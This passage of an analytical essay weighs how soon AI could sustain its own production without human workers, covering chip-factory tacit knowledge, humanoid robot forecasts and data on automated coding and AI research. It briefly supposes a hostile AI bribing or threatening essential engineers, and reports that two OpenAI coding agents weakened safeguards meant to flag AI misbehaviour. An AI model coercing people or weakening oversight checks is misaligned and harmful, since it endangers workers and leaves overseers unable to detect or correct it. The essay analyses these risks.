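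The people working at these sites would also need others to support them. If feeding, housing and caring for one person takes 0.3 of a person's work, and the helpers need the same support, then 250,000 site workers require 250,000/(1 − 0.3), or about 357,000 people in all. If careers last 40 years, about 9,000 of them would retire each year, and somebody would have to train their replacements.

### Scarce specialists and people with earpieces

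An estimate of the minimum workforce should list the skills needed, because a small group can be harder to replace than a large one. Suppose the stack needs 1,000 engineers who can tune a certain machine, only 1,200 people in the world can do it, and training another takes five years. The stack also needs a million people to carry boxes and change parts, but almost any healthy adult could start tomorrow because an AI can tell them what to do through an earpiece.

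If 300 of the thousand engineers quit, the stack is short 100 engineers for up to five years, whereas the AI can replace 300,000 box carriers within weeks if enough people are willing to do the job. AI therefore depends more on the thousand engineers than on any particular million box carriers, although it needs both groups.

Cotra asked how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs. The answer depends on which humans. If tens of millions of people are enough to run the stack, billions of others could disappear without stopping it. But losing a few hundred engineers would stop it if they are responsible for an essential machine. Estimates of the minimum workforce should therefore also identify the smallest group whose absence would stop the stack.

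A thousand engineers who all refused to work would be a serious obstacle to a hostile AI. But a thousand people are easier to bribe or threaten than a million, so the scarcity of essential workers doesn't necessarily make people safer.

Some of the equipment for directing people in this way already exists. TSMC uses smart wearables to help teams in different places work together. *Import AI 480* (Clark, 2026) describes a thin glove from Meta that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand even when an object hides it from a camera. Clark imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear such gloves so that it could guide their work live while collecting data. If robots could learn the same work from that data, the AI might not need the people for long.

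Lee expects AI to be able to run a society of willing people with earpieces at least a decade before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He also doubts that AI would ever depend on just a thousand people. If it needed so few workers, it could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them, however expensive that was. This is a good argument about work that robots do badly or expensively, but it doesn't apply to work they can't do at all, which the last thousand jobs might well be.

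### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Chip making probably employs a disproportionate number of people who are hard to replace. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this may be what economists call tacit knowledge, which isn't written down. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the know-how for fine-tuning an advanced factory as highly specialized and hard to replicate. Without it, too few of the chips work for the factory to be profitable.

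Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese engineer's job is profitable. Cotra also argued that AI may become good enough at learning that it can work the job out again, by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error.

TSMC's practices lend some support to the first reply. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and the company is turning years of manufacturing experience into standardized software processes. That puts a lot of knowledge in a form AI could learn from. But TSMC also sent experts to its suppliers' factories in 2025 to train managers and frontline workers, which suggests that documents were not enough. The number of secrets that employees never wrote down is unknown.

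Lee also questioned how profitable automation would be. Most routine work in chip factories is already automated, and replacing the people who fix the machines might save money on salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra and the moderator, Collier, answered that the gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC can't keep up with demand and the United States lacks trained workers.

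The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain, where a company might employ six people who know how to purify one chemical. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. So for these jobs, Cotra's case depends mostly on the second reply.

How well trial and error would work depends partly on how long each trial takes. A wafer spends months in the factory. If AI needed 20 consecutive attempts of three months each to make usable chips, it would need five years, however intelligent it was. With 10% of existing chips failing each year, about 59% of the computing capacity would be left by then, and AI could recover. If restarting took 30 years, only about 4% would be left. AI could shorten the wait by running many experiments at once, so five years seems survivable as long as the power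 stays on. Tacit knowledge about the power grid may therefore be more urgent than that about chips, because AI would have only days or weeks to rediscover it.

### The two forecasts and what would change them

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in a January post that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

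Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots' bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots aren't useful yet because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that once AI can learn new skills from far less data, automating its own production will mostly require deploying it widely enough and building enough robots. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way off. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and heals when it is cut, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots will take 10 to 20 years.

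Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are. Cotra would also like a graph of progress in robotic hands, and would forecast a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee puts particular weight on cost and ease of repair, and would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as evidence that Lee had been wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

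That number may be about to rise. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026), an investor's report, describes a Tesla production line designed to make a million humanoids a year. At that rate, the line would take under three days to match worldwide sales of full-size humanoids for all of 2025, which implies sales below about 8,200. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the line was still in early production in mid-November. If output started at 8,000 in 2025 and doubled every year, it would pass 100 million a year in 2039. Output of a million in 2027 would be about five years ahead of that schedule.

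The evidence on cost and repair seems much less favorable to Cotra's forecast. Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, it will take 40 years for robots to compete with people on cost in even 10% of job tasks. Past price trends may be a poor guide if companies start making robots by the million, but people would still have to repair them. Anthropic also finds that today's robots can do little of the work in general repair jobs, even in highly controlled settings. If ten million robots each needed an hour of human repair a week, that alone would keep 250,000 people busy full time.

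Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it means if factories fill up with specialized machines while humanoids stay rare. Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms raised $1.7 billion this year, is betting on something like this, and sees humanoids as suited to "low-scale tasks in human environments". Cotra would count the specialized machines as progress, because they would take over more of the stack. Lee would take them as a sign that people will remain essential, since each machine would still need somebody to bring it parts or repair it. The size of the minimum workforce could help settle the disagreement. If it fell from tens of millions to a few hundred thousand and then stayed there for years while automation continued, Lee would look right.

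Cotra also considers a path that needs no humanoids. Superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The minimum workforce could then drop quickly from millions to zero, and statistics on robots and jobs would give little warning. Cotra finds it hard to assign this a very low probability, while Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a specific technology like this would take to build, even assuming a given number of AI workers with given abilities. The only public attempt it identifies is Binder's study of how fast an economy with plenty of robots could expand solar power.

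## AI research and software development as a test case

Most of the AI production stack is too far from full automation to show whether a high automation share leads to independence. Software development and AI research are further along, and companies keep detailed records of both. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

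### What the share of code counts

The 80% figure is based only on who wrote each line, not on who decided it was worth writing or who checked it. Anthropic's engineers still direct Claude and review the results. If an engineer spent a week working out why a training run keeps crashing and then asked Claude for the 20 lines that fix it, Claude would have written 100% of the code for that fix.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure, the amount of AI research and development that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt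 under human supervision, so the work counted in the 26% still involved people.

The growth in Anthropic's output also depends on how it is measured. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

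The effect on the models themselves seems smaller still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

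### OpenAI's study of research tasks

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI tried to measure AI's independence more directly by estimating the share of delegated research tasks that its agents complete without human intervention. The table gives the main figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

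| Type of task | Period | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

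Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed between March and October. Suppose researchers at first split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code. At the success rates in the table, agents would complete 52% of them. If the researchers noticed that agents were bad at serving code and made monitoring 80% of their requests, the overall success rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

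According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect the success rate. For example, if agents clearly succeeded at 46 tasks and clearly failed at 54, but another 50 had no clear outcome, OpenAI would report a success rate of 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the later figures may treat uncertain outcomes differently.

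The September report also counted some successes that needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. The November figures exclude such cases, so they are better evidence of independence.

Both reports leave out much of what researchers do themselves. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output in August. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. A task appears in the statistics only after a researcher has decided that somebody should do it.

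OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about their agents, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access for three months. This is effectively a guess at the removal loss for AI rather than people. If losing the agents would hurt as much as losing 40% of the team, it would presumably hurt less than losing the whole team, so AI research at OpenAI had not reached parity. It could still be close to adequacy, as Cotra believes AI research is, because adequacy only requires AI to make some progress alone.

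### From code to released software

The same gap between code and results appears outside the AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) links the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to records of their AI use. It matches developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and compares how their output changed around the time of adoption.

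The number of code changes developers saved rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The cumulative gain was 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work autonomously. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

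Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. We can use this number in the restaurant kitchen formula, replacing washing up with coding and cooking with all the other work on a release. If the two have equal weight and coding rises by 180%, output rises by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. If the estimate is right, developers already get nearly all the extra releases that faster coding alone can produce.

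This is strong evidence that writing code wasn't the main thing limiting releases. The evidence that human labor was the limit is weaker, because it comes mostly from the gains shrinking between coding and release. The gains could also shrink because developers use easier coding to try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The number of new apps rose moderately in four app marketplaces, but their total usage didn't rise. Slow human work before release can't fully explain that, since the extra apps had already been released. People may not have wanted to spend more time using apps.

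### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces what happened to the extra code at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

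He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, average monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. They accounted for other trends by comparing these developers with coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. The tools weren't randomly assigned, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it was probably well short of a doubling.

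Code review couldn't keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

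If we apply the middle row to the monthly averages, pull requests per developer that received written comments from a human rose only from about eight to nine a month, while the total more than doubled. Pull requests by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision, so the delay is more consistent with a shortage of reviewers' time than with bad code. But the company may have used AI for changes that were harder to review for reasons other than size.

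Review is therefore the best-documented human bottleneck in software. It limited output less than it might have because the company accepted much of the code without human review. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure of quality. Code can cause failures or become hard to maintain without anyone reversing it, and growth in the number of new pull requests lowers the share that are reversals.

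*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review in open-source AI projects generally became rarer as signs of automation increased. A person other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, although this gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed them.

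### Amdahl's law

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into the same problem with human code review and considers it a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was thinking about programs in which only some parts could run faster on several processors.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction p of the work k times as fast. That work now takes p/k, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up of the whole project, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

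S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows without limit, p/k approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If p is 90%, the whole project can become at most ten times as fast. A project that used to take 40 hours, 36 of them spent coding, still takes four hours even if the coding becomes instantaneous.

| Speed-up of 90% of the work | Speed-up of the whole | Time spent on the other 10% of the work |
|---|---|---|
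| None | 1 | 10% |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 92% |
| Instantaneous | 10 | 100% |

The last column shows the Baumol effect measured in hours instead of money. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

The fraction p is a share of the original working time, which can be very different from the share of code that AI writes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, but the estimated speed-up was only 1.46 times. Amdahl's law gives that result if AI makes 32% of the original work instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged.

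The law also helps interpret Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and took half of an engineer's time before AI, even instantaneous coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise would require the other work to have taken at most an eighth of the time. Otherwise, engineers must be cutting the other work or writing more code per project. The latter is at least part of the explanation, because Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude to do cleanup and build exploratory tools that they would previously have skipped.

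Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay the same. If people spend four hours reviewing each project and then decide that two are enough, the limit in the example rises from a tenfold to a twentyfold speedup. A company can therefore exceed the original limit without automating anything else, as long as it can do without some of the human work.

### Speed-ups and removal loss

A speed-up compares people with AI to people without it. If a team works ten times as fast with AI, losing the AI would cut its output by 90%. The speed-up doesn't measure how much output the team would lose without its people.

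Suppose AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous on two teams. Amdahl's law gives both the same tenfold speed-up. On the first team, people spend their remaining time approving changes that AI could approve just as well, so nothing would be lost if they left. On the second, people choose which experiments to run, which AI can't do at all, so output would fall to zero without them.

A small speed-up doesn't prove that people are necessary either. If a research project spends 90% of its time waiting for chips to finish training runs, doing everything else instantly would speed it up by only 11%. The speed-up would be that small even if AI could replace every researcher on the project. This is a real possibility in AI research, where OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

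Better experiments wouldn't remove the problem as long as people take part throughout. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model helps people more, but estimating removal loss would require comparing these results with what each model could do alone.

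### Whether the human steps are still necessary

One could argue that all this evidence is about a brief transition. On this view, AI will soon be able to do the steps that people still do, some of which survive only because of company habit or policy.

Rapid recent progress gives this argument some force. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided doubled in seven months, and the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter in six months. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the results.

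The remaining gap may take longer than a few months to close. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents failed to complete unaided fell from 77% to 54% between March and October. If it keeps falling by the same proportion each month, it will halve in about 14 months. Better agents could speed this up, but part of the fall so far may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

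Choosing a problem and judging which results to trust look like the hardest steps to automate. Anthropic tested a similar skill using 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model's answer was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do.

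OpenAI's researchers report a similar change. According to The Rundown AI, they said in interviews that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. Others still complained about the agents' research judgment.

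The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that ran mostly without people. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

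The removal loss for that part of the project was apparently below zero. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Many research problems also have no score that an agent can keep trying to raise. Epoch AI has tested more broadly whether AI can automate AI research and development, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it can't yet.

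Some human steps seem to exist only because of habit or policy. The software company cut the share of its pull requests that people reviewed from 89% to 68%, with no visible jump in reversals, so at least some of the earlier reviews were probably unnecessary. At Anthropic, Claude has diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken research pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, though it could presumably have deployed it itself.

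Other reviews may catch rare but serious mistakes. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website and missed the other two-thirds. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. A company could drop human review for months and see no harm until something like this happened.

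Companies may also keep people involved after AI can do all the work. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because it is uncertain whether AI systems share our goals. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so his view could well affect how the company works. If Anthropic required human approval for every major training run, people would remain a bottleneck by design, and the removal loss in its research could fall to zero without changing who did the work.
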